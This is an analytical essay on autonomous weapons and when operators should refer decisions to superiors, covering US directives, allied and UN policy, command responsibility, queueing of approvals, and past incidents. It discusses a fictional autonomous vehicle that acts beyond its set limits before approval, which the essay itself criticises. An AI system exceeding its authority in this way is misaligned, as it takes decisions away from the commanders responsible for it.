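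A commander who is unsure whether a weapon needs review may have no obvious place to ask. The working group advises the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command on this question. The directive does not list the regional combatant commanders among those who may request this advice, although they must prevent unapproved uses.

### Two permissions from different officials

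An operator needs both permission under the ROE and a weapon approved for the purpose. If the people on the pier are enemy fighters and the ROE permit attacks on them, the ship's captain may order the crew to fire, but neither the captain nor the admiral above has the authority to approve the gun's automatic mode for this use. Conversely, a munition may have full approval for hunting radars, but an under secretary's approval does not override ROE that forbid the force to cross the border to reach one.

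| Decision | Who makes it under the US system |
|---|---|
| Whether to attack a given target | The commander with authority under the ROE, up to the secretary of defence or the president |
| Whether to develop an autonomous weapon that needs review | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman |
| Whether to field that weapon, or a substantially changed version | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
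| Whether to skip the review in an emergency | Deputy secretary of defence, at the request of an under secretary or the vice chairman |

The officials who review weapons are outside the operational chain of command, so a request for a supplemental measure can go from commander to commander and reach the secretary without any reviewer seeing it. An operator who refers a decision upward may therefore get a clear yes from someone who has no power to approve the weapon for that use, and even a commander who knows the ROE well may not notice that this approval is missing.

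When only the weapon's approval is missing, the crew can often select the targets themselves and fire the gun manually, if the gun has passed its tests for that mode and they have trained in it. This doesn't work when the ROE forbid the attack, because the prohibition applies whoever selects the target.

The two kinds of approval also take very different amounts of time. A superior might answer a request for new ROE during the mission, but the senior review is part of developing and buying weapons, so a crew without that approval can assume it won't come that day. Even ordinary approvals can be slow. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons as historically lengthy, and the November 2026 memo it covered was an attempt to reform them.

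### When communications fail

The 2023 directive has no separate rule for lost communications, though it lists "communications degradation" among the possible causes of failure. Its general rule is that a weapon unable to stay within its intended limits must stop or get operator input, so if the link is also down, the weapon must stop. An autonomous weapon that loses the link but is still within its limits can continue and attack, since by definition it needs no further operator input.

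The 2012 edition said more explicitly that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, if they lost contact, were not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition drops that sentence, but its definitions partly cover the same case. A drone that began choosing its own targets whenever the signal dropped would have an autonomous mode, and would need senior review unless another exemption covered it.

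The directive is harder to apply to supervised weapons, which it defines by the operator's ability to step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Jamming can remove that ability in the middle of an attack. The reason for the exemption suggests that the weapon should then stop, but the directive does not explicitly require this, and stopping could leave a vehicle undefended when it most needs protection.

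Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, reads the directive more strictly. He says a US weapon that cannot finish its mission within its limits must get guidance from a human operator or, failing that, destroy itself or return to base. The directive does not mention self-destruction or returning to base. It requires the engagement to end, and a weapon could also end it by circling until the link returned. Deveraux is probably right that the requirement is an extra burden for units with poor communications, whichever of these designs they have.

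The link between the operator and headquarters can also fail, and the directive does not cover that. An operator who can still contact the drone but not a superior can give the drone new input only within the authority the operator already has.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The update is meant to ensure that the department adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the designated succession of people who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective, but it does not specify who may approve a new use of a weapon. It also directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary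 barriers to rapid deployment", so the revision could shorten the senior review rather than strengthen it.

The deadline fell on 3 September. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the news outlet NOTUS described the directive as a relatively obscure document that had become central to an argument in Washington about the use of AI in bombing. It is unclear whether the department had issued the update by early December 2026. The 2023 edition is the latest whose contents are known, and parts of it may already be out of date.

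Congress may also write the directive's review process into law, which would make it harder for a future secretary to abandon. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would do this, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would also require that weapons allow operators to supervise and intervene, and that they record their target-selection data and logic. It would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records could show whether an operator had gone beyond what a weapon's approval covered, which is difficult to reconstruct from memory. However, the bill gives much of the checking to the Pentagon's operational testing office, and the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

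Suppliers can also limit how a force uses AI through their contracts. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic rejected changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted vendors to accept "any lawful use", responded with what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions. In line with the Pentagon's position, the June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the forces depend on. Introducing an assessment by its fellows Nguyen and Horowitz, the Council on Foreign Relations said the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command and not with external regulators. If the government enforces the memorandum, ROE, orders and official approvals will set the limits on an operator, and suppliers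 will have little say.

### Deveraux's proposal for guidance by level of command

Deveraux mainly objects that the directive explains how to get an autonomous weapon approved but offers little guidance on how to use one. By his count, it uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without specifying what a commander should do. He proposes defining human judgement across the whole engagement, from the weapon's design to the investigation after a mistake, and paying less attention to what the operator can do in the last moments of a strike. His guidance would have four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

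Operators would earn a formal certification through classes and simulated missions. One organisation, perhaps the Army's artillery or aviation centre, would be in charge of training and doctrine.

The pillar of authority is the most relevant to referral. A trained and certified staff would plan a lawful engagement, a commander with release authority would approve it, and policy would state that this satisfies the requirement for human judgement. The commander's level would depend on the theatre and the weapon. Deveraux suggests a division or joint task force for weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion for less controversial ones. US forces already divide authority this way for long-range missiles and scatterable mines. Deveraux warns that reserving every launch for the secretary or a combatant commander would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon.

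Staff would set most restrictions in the plan for the operation. They would use a checklist to set flight paths, engagement areas and how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and would narrow the list of targets for each phase. They would also record why the situation called for an autonomous weapon, such as poor communications or a lack of available aircraft. The department could add general prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking people or wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. Deveraux prefers a list of forbidden actions to a short list of permitted targets because it leaves commanders more room to judge. To support accountability, qualified investigators would examine each mistake, and their findings could go into a shared database like the one for aviation accidents.

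Under this scheme, operators would probably refer fewer decisions during a mission, because commanders would have made more of them beforehand. Operators would also know more precisely when to ask. For example, if the plan allows a weapon to operate for two hours without contact and the search needs three, whoever approved the plan would decide whether to allow the extra hour.

Deveraux addresses some of the objections in the monograph. He quotes the philosophers Leonard Kahn, who argues that no algorithm can determine whether someone is a combatant, and Robert Sparrow, who holds that a target's legitimacy depends on context and often on politics. Deveraux replies that forces need not use autonomous weapons against people, and that Sparrow accepts their use in roles where surrender is seldom an issue. This reply is convincing when the target is a radar site, but it is weaker as a defense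 of the policy Deveraux recommends, which would let commanders attack anything not expressly forbidden.

Timing is a more serious difficulty, because staff officers who approve an engagement area at noon cannot know that a bus will stop there at two. The Sanremo handbook requires attackers to reassess when circumstances change after approval, but a weapon out of contact can reassess only as far as its designers have allowed. Tight limits on time and area reduce this risk but do not remove it. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence whose standard for human judgement Deveraux adopts, thought direct human control of every step would be impractical and would overburden operators in combat. That may be true, but it concerns the difficulty of keeping a person involved and does not address the risk to people on the bus.

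Deveraux also wants to redefine "the loop" so broadly that every weapon would count as under human control. But the phrase could then no longer be used to distinguish a careful attack from a careless one. Staff would have to make that distinction with the checklist, and they would often be the same people who wanted to launch. Approving release at battalion level would also mean deciding without a senior officer's wider knowledge of policy.

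### British, French and NATO policy

Allied policies generally require human responsibility but rarely name the officer who may change a weapon's task. The British defence ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People may provide it by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits in advance. The paper does not specify which level of command may alter those limits later.

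In a 2021 opinion, the French Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, rejected lethal weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. It accepted partly autonomous weapons to which the military command assigns tasks within limits of time and space. On this view, only the command may widen a weapon's task, though the opinion does not specify which ranks hold that power.

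NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They do not replace the members' own procedures for approving weapons. A NATO commander might therefore have the authority to order a new kind of attack with a weapon that the country supplying it had never approved for that use. The missing approval would limit the operator much as a national caveat in the ROE does.

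### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. In 2019 their group of experts agreed on guiding principles. Under one, people must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Under another, states should operate these weapons "within a responsible chain of human command and control". The principles are not binding on states and do not specify which decisions an operator must pass up that chain. A government could plausibly claim to follow them whether it let battalions decide or required a minister to approve every launch.

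Later work was more specific about limits on weapons than about ranks. According to Deveraux, the experts' 2023 report advised states to limit the types of target a weapon can engage and how long, where and on what scale it operates. The United States had made a similar case in 2018, comparing a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex with artillery fire on the same area. Delegates have found it harder to agree on human control. Some considered both "meaningful human control" and the American phrase "appropriate human judgment" too vague, and Russia argued in 2024 that such concepts only politicised the discussion.

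On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. For now, each state decides which level of command may give an autonomous weapon a new target or mission.

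## Legal and theoretical arguments for and against referral

A government needs reasons for referring some decisions to a superior and leaving others with the operator, but few writers discuss that choice directly. Most legal and theoretical work is about human control over machines in general, though much of it also applies to the relationship between an operator and a superior.

### Vestner's argument

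In 2021 Vestner, a specialist in security and law at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, compared the documents that armed forces use to prepare and run operations. He concluded that doctrine can set general principles for AI, while ROE can turn those principles into instructions for a particular mission.

On his account, ROE could confine a system to a geographical zone and a list of tasks. Outside those limits, it would not act on the information it processed. ROE could also impose time checks and permit or forbid attacks on specific targets in advance. They could set a different level of autonomy for each type or phase of operation and specify how the operator must monitor the system. For example, a drone might search by itself in open country but need its operator's approval for every attack near a town.

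Vestner also suggests that ROE could require the system to flag unexpected events. They could also limit the authority of its operator or commander, which "may force them to refer up in the chain of command". He thinks this could be a significant function of ROE in human-machine teams. With both provisions in place, a handover from the system could lead to a referral by the operator.

Vestner argues that rules of engagement suit the purpose because they already combine political, military and legal limits, and because public policies call for human control without specifying what it means in practice. He cites sources for time checks and levels of autonomy, but not for zones and tasks, flagging or referral.

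The link between limited authority and referral needs little evidence because someone who lacks authority for an action must either obtain it or refrain. But Vestner simply asserts that referral could be significant for human-machine teams. He does not discuss whether superiors decide better than operators, how long they take or what happens when nobody answers. His argument also concerns what ROE can do, so it does not establish a general duty to refer every surprise.

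The referral procedure depends on the system detecting unexpected situations. In April 2026 the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that a machine-learning system can give confident but wrong answers when conditions differ from its training data. Neither the system nor its operator can reliably detect these failures in real time, so the system may fail to flag the cases that most need referral.

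Vestner also suggests that AI could help manage the ROE, including the authority given to each level of command. An operator might then learn at once whether a decision was theirs to make, which could prevent some needless requests. But he warns that such software must not exceed the authority people have given it, and that people may struggle to oversee ROE that become more detailed and change more quickly. Operators who could not keep up might have to ask more often.

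### Reasons for a more senior decision

Political control is the most familiar reason for referral. In the Sanremo handbook's Restore Stability example, the superior knew of diplomatic plans that nobody could have seen from the ship.

Referral also slows decisions down, which can be an advantage. Vestner warns that AI may speed up war until people can no longer follow events, leading to accidents and unintended escalation. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, cites a list by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price of nine roles that people can play in automated decisions, one of which is to add friction. A superior who must approve a new kind of attack can provide that friction, while the operator continues with tasks that are already approved.

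Referral can also make decisions more consistent. If 40 operators have to interpret the same vague limit, some will probably attack targets that others would leave alone. A single approver can apply one standard and notice when several operators report the same problem. However, a mistaken approver may repeat one error across the whole force.

A headquarters can also provide legal advice and a wider view of the campaign. In weighing civilian harm against military advantage, the operator may have the better view of the street, but headquarters staff know whether destroying the target would open a supply route or achieve very little. Military lawyers usually draft the ROE, so they may know what a disputed rule was meant to prevent.

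Sometimes a senior commander can change the method of attack. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula (2023), a retired US Air Force general, gives an example from his command of the operation that enforced a no-fly zone over northern Iraq. When Iraqi forces put air-defence weapons near sites protected by the law of armed conflict, he directed the use of inert bombs, which contain no explosive, so that his forces could destroy the weapons lawfully. The essay does not describe a request from a pilot, but a subordinate might not have had the authority or equipment to choose this option.

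Referral identifies a person who answers for the decision. DiNapoli imagines a commander who sends an AI-enabled drone to attack a man aged 30 to 40 in a blue hat within a small map square. If the drone kills a civilian because several men there match the description, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistakes a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with people who designed or tested the system.

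Naming an approver makes it clearer who authorised the attack, but the approver's decision may not be the only cause of a mistake. DiNapoli borrows the phrase "moral crumple zone" from the researcher Madeleine Elish for the tendency to blame the person operating a human-machine system when its design was also at fault. A superior who approves a request based on a faulty display could be unfairly blamed in the same way.

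### Command responsibility

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report and punish them. The doctrine applies at every level, up to the civilian leaders of the armed forces. Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, uses it to define meaningful human control over autonomous weapons.

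Miller, also a US Army lawyer, points out that commanders control an operation through planning, training and limits on the use of force, not by controlling every pull of a trigger. He therefore argues that an autonomous weapon must allow commanders to understand its capabilities and explain them to their forces, restrict at least when and where it operates, and investigate why it did something unexpected.

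Referral is one possible precaution under this model. Miller lists common measures that commanders use to limit civilian harm, including ROE, protected areas, time limits and a higher level of approval for actions that carry a serious risk of such harm. The law does not require any particular measure, so a commander who can make an attack safe enough by confining it to an empty road may not need to approve each target.

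His main example is an imaginary anti-tank weapon that mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander could limit it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little civilian traffic and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might also need to set no-fire areas. If the weapon could not reliably tell tanks from civilian vehicles in the streets, a person would have to supervise it more directly.

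Suppose the operator of this weapon asks to follow some tanks into a town, beyond the boundary set for the attack. That boundary was one of the precautions that made the attack lawful, so a superior who moves it needs another way of protecting civilians, such as having a person confirm each target. If the superior approves the request without a new precaution, both the superior and the operator could be taking part in an unlawful attack.

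Commanders must also seek information reasonably available to them. According to Miller, they may not rely unreasonably on assurances from superiors or subordinates. A superior who has access to live video should not simply accept an operator's statement that a courtyard is empty. A lower commander who knows that a weapon is unreliable in rain cannot excuse a bad attack by saying that headquarters had called the weapon dependable. In that case, the higher commander might also face discipline for failing to train subordinates properly.

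Miller's treatment of accidents offers another argument for referral. A commander may not be liable for a weapon's first unforeseeable error, but must have it investigated and reconsider how far to trust the weapon. Operators working separately might each think an error was the first. If they all report upward, a superior can recognise the pattern, although a rule requiring only reports would achieve this without making anyone wait for permission.

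### Precautions while a request is pending

The law of armed conflict requires precautions before and during an attack. The main treaty text is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to refrain from an attack if that harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Miller notes that the country supports many of its provisions.

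Article 57 also requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The provision does not specify who must act. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty applies only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Under that interpretation, it matters who can stop a weapon while a request is going up the chain of command.

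Suppose an operator asks to attack a truck and waits ten minutes for an answer. While the request is pending, nobody has decided on the attack, so there is nothing to cancel. But the operator is helping to plan it, and should keep watching the truck and correct the request if the facts change. A superior who approves the request has decided on an attack and must also take feasible precautions. The operator may still be the only person who can see a family climb into the truck, and must hold fire if that happens, despite the approval.

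The problem is harder if the weapon is already in flight. An operator might notice something odd and ask a superior whether a loitering munition should continue, but the munition could dive before the superior answers. Once it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful, an operator who can stop it must do so without waiting for permission.

When there is only a doubt, ROE can require the weapon to hold until the superior answers. The operator can then stop an attack but not resume it without approval. Holding also carries risks because a munition may run out of fuel, so the plan needs a safe place for it to land or destroy itself.

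The operator may also stop looking for civilians because a colonel has taken over the decision, while the colonel assumes that the operator would report any change. A request can reduce this danger by stating when the target was last observed and who is watching it. The approval can then expire if that person loses sight of the target. Referral adds a second person with legal duties, but the operator keeps the duties that come with being able to see the target and stop the weapon.

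### When the superior knows less

An operator may have followed a vehicle for an hour and learned how its passengers behave. A superior who sees only a short message and one image could easily make a worse decision, even with more experience and a lawyer present. Delay makes this more likely because the information is older by the time the superior decides.

The usual reply is that the operator and the superior know different things. DiNapoli makes a similar point about people and machines, comparing the person in control to a conductor who directs an orchestra without playing every instrument. Similarly, a superior can decide whether the force may attack across a border without repeating the operator's identification of the target. The operator should therefore ask a narrow question about the border and state separately how certain the identification is.

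Referral works well when the doubt is about policy or authority, but less well when it is about what is happening on the ground. If the operator cannot tell whether a man is carrying a rifle or a shovel, a superior looking at the same blurred image may have nothing useful to add, and another camera angle would help more. Rules of engagement that require operators to refer every uncertain identification may therefore slow decisions without making them much better.

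A superior may also rely on AI. Vestner warns that military staff may lack the time or understanding to question a system's recommendations, so that the system in effect issues orders to people. The superior's answer to the operator would then not really be a human judgement. Referral provides an independent check only if the superior has some information or reasoning beyond the recommendation the operator has already seen.

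### When the chance may pass

Delay can allow a target to escape or an enemy to attack first. Deptula argues that the side that can find, identify and attack targets more quickly has a significant advantage. He adds that faster attacks can end a war sooner and so reduce civilian and military casualties on both sides. This claim is about war in general, and his essay includes no measurements of the effect.

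Deptula also gives a reason why speed sometimes matters less with uncrewed aircraft. They can usually stay over an area longer than crewed aircraft, so their operators have more time to observe a target before using force. If a drone can watch a parked missile launcher for another two hours, waiting ten minutes for approval may do little harm. The same wait could be disastrous if the launcher's crew is preparing to fire.

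A force can often attack a missed target later, but it cannot undo an attack on the wrong building. This supports waiting for a higher commander's decision when the operator has serious doubts and the target is unlikely to disappear. The argument doesn't apply when the delay exposes other people to an immediate attack, and the right of unit self-defence already allows a commander to respond to many such attacks without asking permission.

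### When communications fail

Referral is impossible if the enemy jams the link to headquarters, so a force that always requires approval may give its enemy an easy way to stop it from acting. A supervised weapon can similarly lose contact with its operator, and Miller suggests that commanders should be able to decide before the mission what the weapon will do if that happens.

If the use would be lawful without supervision, the commander could instruct the weapon to continue attacking when the communications link fails. If supervision is necessary to comply with the law, the weapon must stop attacking when the link fails. If it cannot follow either instruction, and nobody can protect it against jamming, the commander should plan as though it were fully autonomous, which may rule out its use in a crowded area.

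Rules of engagement (ROE) could specify in advance which requests to headquarters count as refused if no answer arrives and which actions the operator may take alone. Treating silence as refusal gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, but an impatient operator has a reason not to try very hard to get through if silence counts as consent. Refusal is the safer default for an attack outside the agreed limits, because otherwise an operator would have more authority with a broken radio than with a working one.

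### Mission command and initiative

The broadest objection to referral comes from mission command, in which superiors explain what they want to achieve and let subordinates choose how to do it. Subordinates who have to keep referring decisions upward may lose the habit of acting on their own judgement and may miss opportunities their superiors would have wanted them to take.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, apply this reasoning to robots. They argue that constant human control depends on communications that an enemy can attack and removes much of the speed that makes autonomy useful. They would replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission and the machine works out the details.

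Their main example is a fictional medical evacuation. An enemy attack badly wounds a soldier, and air-defence threats prevent a helicopter from landing, so the commander sends the soldier to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. After comparing three routes, the commander chooses one partly hidden by trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report back if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

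Dust on the track soon makes the vehicle easier to detect. The vehicle slows down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey time, and informs the commander without asking for permission. Then a fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message fails because the area has no communications. The vehicle takes the detour immediately. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves it.

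Hepworth and colleagues see this as successful mission command, since the vehicle broke a limit to serve the commander's larger purpose. But an approval that arrives during the detour cannot have authorised its start, which is a problem for their argument. The commander might also have refused because of information the vehicle lacked, such as an ambush on the other track. The order is also unclear about whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer or only send a notice.

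The vehicle's choice is easy to accept because it had a patient on board, and stopping could have killed him. An armed drone that crossed a boundary to attack a target under the same reasoning would be using force without authority. Hepworth and colleagues intend their approach to cover autonomous weapons as well, so they need a stricter rule for limits on force than for a delay on the road.

Hepworth and colleagues also revise an earlier assessment by Robert Bunker, who gave mixed answers on whether machines could share a commander's understanding, follow intent, follow orders, and use disciplined initiative. They change all four answers to yes, with qualifications for understanding and initiative, based on the evacuation story. Because they wrote the story themselves, it illustrates what they mean but is not evidence that a real machine would behave that way. They agree with Bunker that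 mutual trust, a central principle of mission command between people, does not apply to machines.

Mission command allows limits on a subordinate's freedom. Cherry and Johnson (2020), in *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compare an autonomous system with a platoon of US Marines. The platoon can choose how to carry out its mission, but it must obey the law of armed conflict, ROE and other orders. Its leader may therefore still have to ask before crossing a boundary. The objection to referral based on mission command is strongest against rules that cover routine choices, where the superior has no particular reason to keep control.

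The fictional commander's order was a compromise that let the vehicle handle small delays itself but required a message about larger ones. ROE for an armed system could similarly let an operator act freely on some matters, act and report on others, and ask before attacking outside the agreed limits.

### Delegation in advance

A commander can answer many objections to referral by setting limits before the mission, as Deveraux proposes. The operator can then act at once within those limits, even if someone jams the link. Engineers could build some of these limits into the machine as encoded rules or advance directives.

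DiNapoli defends this arrangement by arguing that people can control a system when they design and test it, operate it or supervise it, and that less involvement in one of these roles requires more in another. He gives the example of a father who lets his own well-taught child walk ahead in a park but watches a neighbour's child more closely. By the same reasoning, a commander who will not be available during an attack should put more work into the limits and training beforehand.

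DiNapoli reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross was unsure whether control during development and deployment could make up for having little or none when a weapon selects and attacks a target. In 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, proposed that a commander or operator must be able to notice and react to unanticipated situations that arise after planning. DiNapoli considers a general requirement for intervention too narrow and inconsistent with what states already do.

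The disagreement is partly about how well a commander can predict the conditions of an attack, which is also a difficulty for Deveraux's scheme. Besides limiting the time and area, a commander can state which changes cancel the permission and can keep someone available for cases outside it. If the permission is so broad that nothing falls outside it, the commander has given up the control that referral was supposed to preserve.

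Operators also need to know which uses a system's designers never approved. ARI proposes that Congress require a document for each military AI system describing its training data, known failures, and suitable and unsuitable uses. An operator could then recognise an unapproved task before the mission and refer it up the chain of command while there is still time for a considered answer.

### Minimum decision times

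ARI's main proposal in April 2026 was a law giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system attacks with lethal force. Operational commanders could waive the minimum when a mission required it, but Congress would have to be notified. The law would exempt defensive systems for which any delay would be unacceptable, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles.

The five-second figure comes partly from research on drivers taking over from automated cars. According to ARI, people with less than about three seconds cannot form even a basic understanding of a situation. Understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. ARI therefore describes five seconds as a minimum for possible human judgement, not a comfortable amount of time.

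ARI's proposal of five seconds is inconsistent with its claim that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a machine's recommendation. If that claim is true, five seconds would not be enough for the purpose of the law. A driver watching a road also has a different task from an operator judging whether a distant person is a fighter. Five seconds might be enough to notice an obvious mistake, such as a hospital marked as a target, but the driving research does not establish that it is enough for a difficult legal judgement.

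Five seconds is too short for a referral, but an operator could stop an attack in that time and then contact a superior, provided the weapon stays on hold until the superior answers. A minimum decision time therefore protects the first step in a referral. It also makes removing that time a matter for a commander and, later, Congress, which itself moves a decision upward.

A minimum review time for superiors might also be useful. ARI cites research showing that time pressure makes people more likely to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. A superior with a queue of requests could do the same. But a compulsory delay for every approval would waste time on easy questions, so a force would have to limit it to decisions with serious consequences.

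### A rule for deciding when to refer

The arguments on both sides suggest a simple rule: refer a decision when the expected gain from a better decision exceeds the expected cost of delay. This can be written as

(p − q) × H > C

where p is the chance that the operator would decide wrongly, q is the chance that the superior would, H is the harm from a wrong decision and C is the expected cost of waiting.

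In an invented case, the operator has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and the superior has a 4 per cent chance. If a wrong decision would cause 100 units of harm, referral prevents an average of 6 units. There is also a 20 per cent chance that the target will escape during the wait, which would cause 20 units of harm. The expected harm from delay is 4 units, so referral is worthwhile. If the chance of escape rises to 50 per cent, that harm rises to 10 units and the operator should decide.

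The same rule can set a time limit. If each minute of waiting causes 2 units of harm, a referral that prevents 6 units of harm is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within three minutes. If the superior knows less than the operator and is more likely to be wrong, referral does harm even when the answer is immediate.

Nobody has reliable numbers of this kind for a real attack. The harms also fall on different people, since a mistaken attack harms civilians while a delay may harm a force's own soldiers. A government must decide how to weigh these harms, and it cannot use the calculation to excuse an attack that the law forbids.

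The rule is therefore more useful to the people who write ROE than to an operator during a mission. They can use it to choose which decisions to delegate and which to reserve. Once they have reserved a decision, the operator must either request permission or leave the target alone, even if the calculation seems to favour acting.

### How many requests a headquarters can handle

The harm from delay also depends on how many other operators are referring decisions. For example, if a headquarters is responsible for 40 systems, and each produces two exceptions an hour that an operator must refer, the headquarters receives 80 requests an hour. At three minutes each, considering them would take four hours of work every hour.

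If 80 requests came in each hour and each took three minutes to review, four approvers could keep up only if the requests arrived at regular intervals and nobody took a break or needed longer than three minutes. Real requests would arrive irregularly, so the four would fall behind and have no spare time to catch up. A single approver would have only 45 seconds for each request, which would leave little time to examine it.

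A standard queueing formula roughly estimates the waiting times. It assumes that requests arrive at random and take three minutes on average, with some taking much longer than others.

| Requests an hour | Approvers | Share of time they are busy | Average wait before someone starts on a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 80 | 5 | 80% | About 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 80 | 6 | 67% | About 26 seconds |
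| 20 | 2 | 50% | About 1 minute |

The last row shows the effect of delegating decisions in advance. If operators can settle three-quarters of the exceptions themselves, only 20 requests an hour remain, which two approvers can handle. Those two would have more time for hard cases than four approvers facing the full load, provided the delegated decisions were the easier ones.

However, averages understate the delay when many requests arrive at once. Jamming or a sudden movement of refugees could affect all 40 systems at the same time. With five approvers taking three minutes over each request, the last operator would wait 24 minutes for an answer, even if no further requests arrived. The commander could settle a problem common to every system with a single instruction to the whole force, but if each operator was looking at a different group of people, somebody would have to examine each case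 separately while the weapons held fire.

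## Investigations of past incidents

Investigations of incidents offer a partial check on these arguments because they record who had authority to fire, what the machines showed and how long people had to decide. They also help to distinguish three failures: an operator who may act without approval trusts a wrong display, a superior approves an attack based on the same wrong information the operator has, or a required approval comes too late. A superior can correct a display error only with better information than the operator has, and the requirement to ask for approval causes the third failure.

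### The operator trusts a wrong display

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computer classifies the objects its radar detects. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The system had also sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning.

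The battery's main task was to protect ground troops from missiles, but its ROE also let it fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. The crew had about one minute to decide and did not need anyone's approval. US investigators found that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their ROE, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the ROE, but counted them among the causes of the accident because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft the system had misclassified.

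A superior might have prevented the attack. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. If the ROE had required approval, the crew would have had to describe the track over that relay and receive an answer within a minute.

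Waiting alone might have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, according to the Ministry of Defence. This supports the view that referral can help by slowing a decision down, even if the superior knows no more than the operator. But if the display had been right, the Patriot crew could have died while waiting.

People at a higher level could have reduced the danger before the war. The computer's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, but the board thought they should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, calculated that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during a campaign in which Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Army had nevertheless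 trained its crews to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. A crew looking at one track for one minute could not be expected to work out how often such a track was friendly, but their commanders could have considered this when they approved the ROE.

Operators can also be wrong when several sources agree. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger describes a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan in August 2009. He was leading a platoon that had been fighting for 20 hours. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was following his patrol and getting closer, his snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to shoot, but they fired on the wrong location, wounding two Rangers. A ricochet nearly blinded one of them. He told his commander at once that the decision had been his.

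The article does not mention any rule that required Ramos to ask first, and he had little reason to think he should. A rule requiring people to refer doubtful cases would not have applied, because he had no doubt. A commander who knew where every friendly unit was might have stopped him, but the account does not establish whether anyone had that information. Ramos thinks software that could combine the reports and point out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

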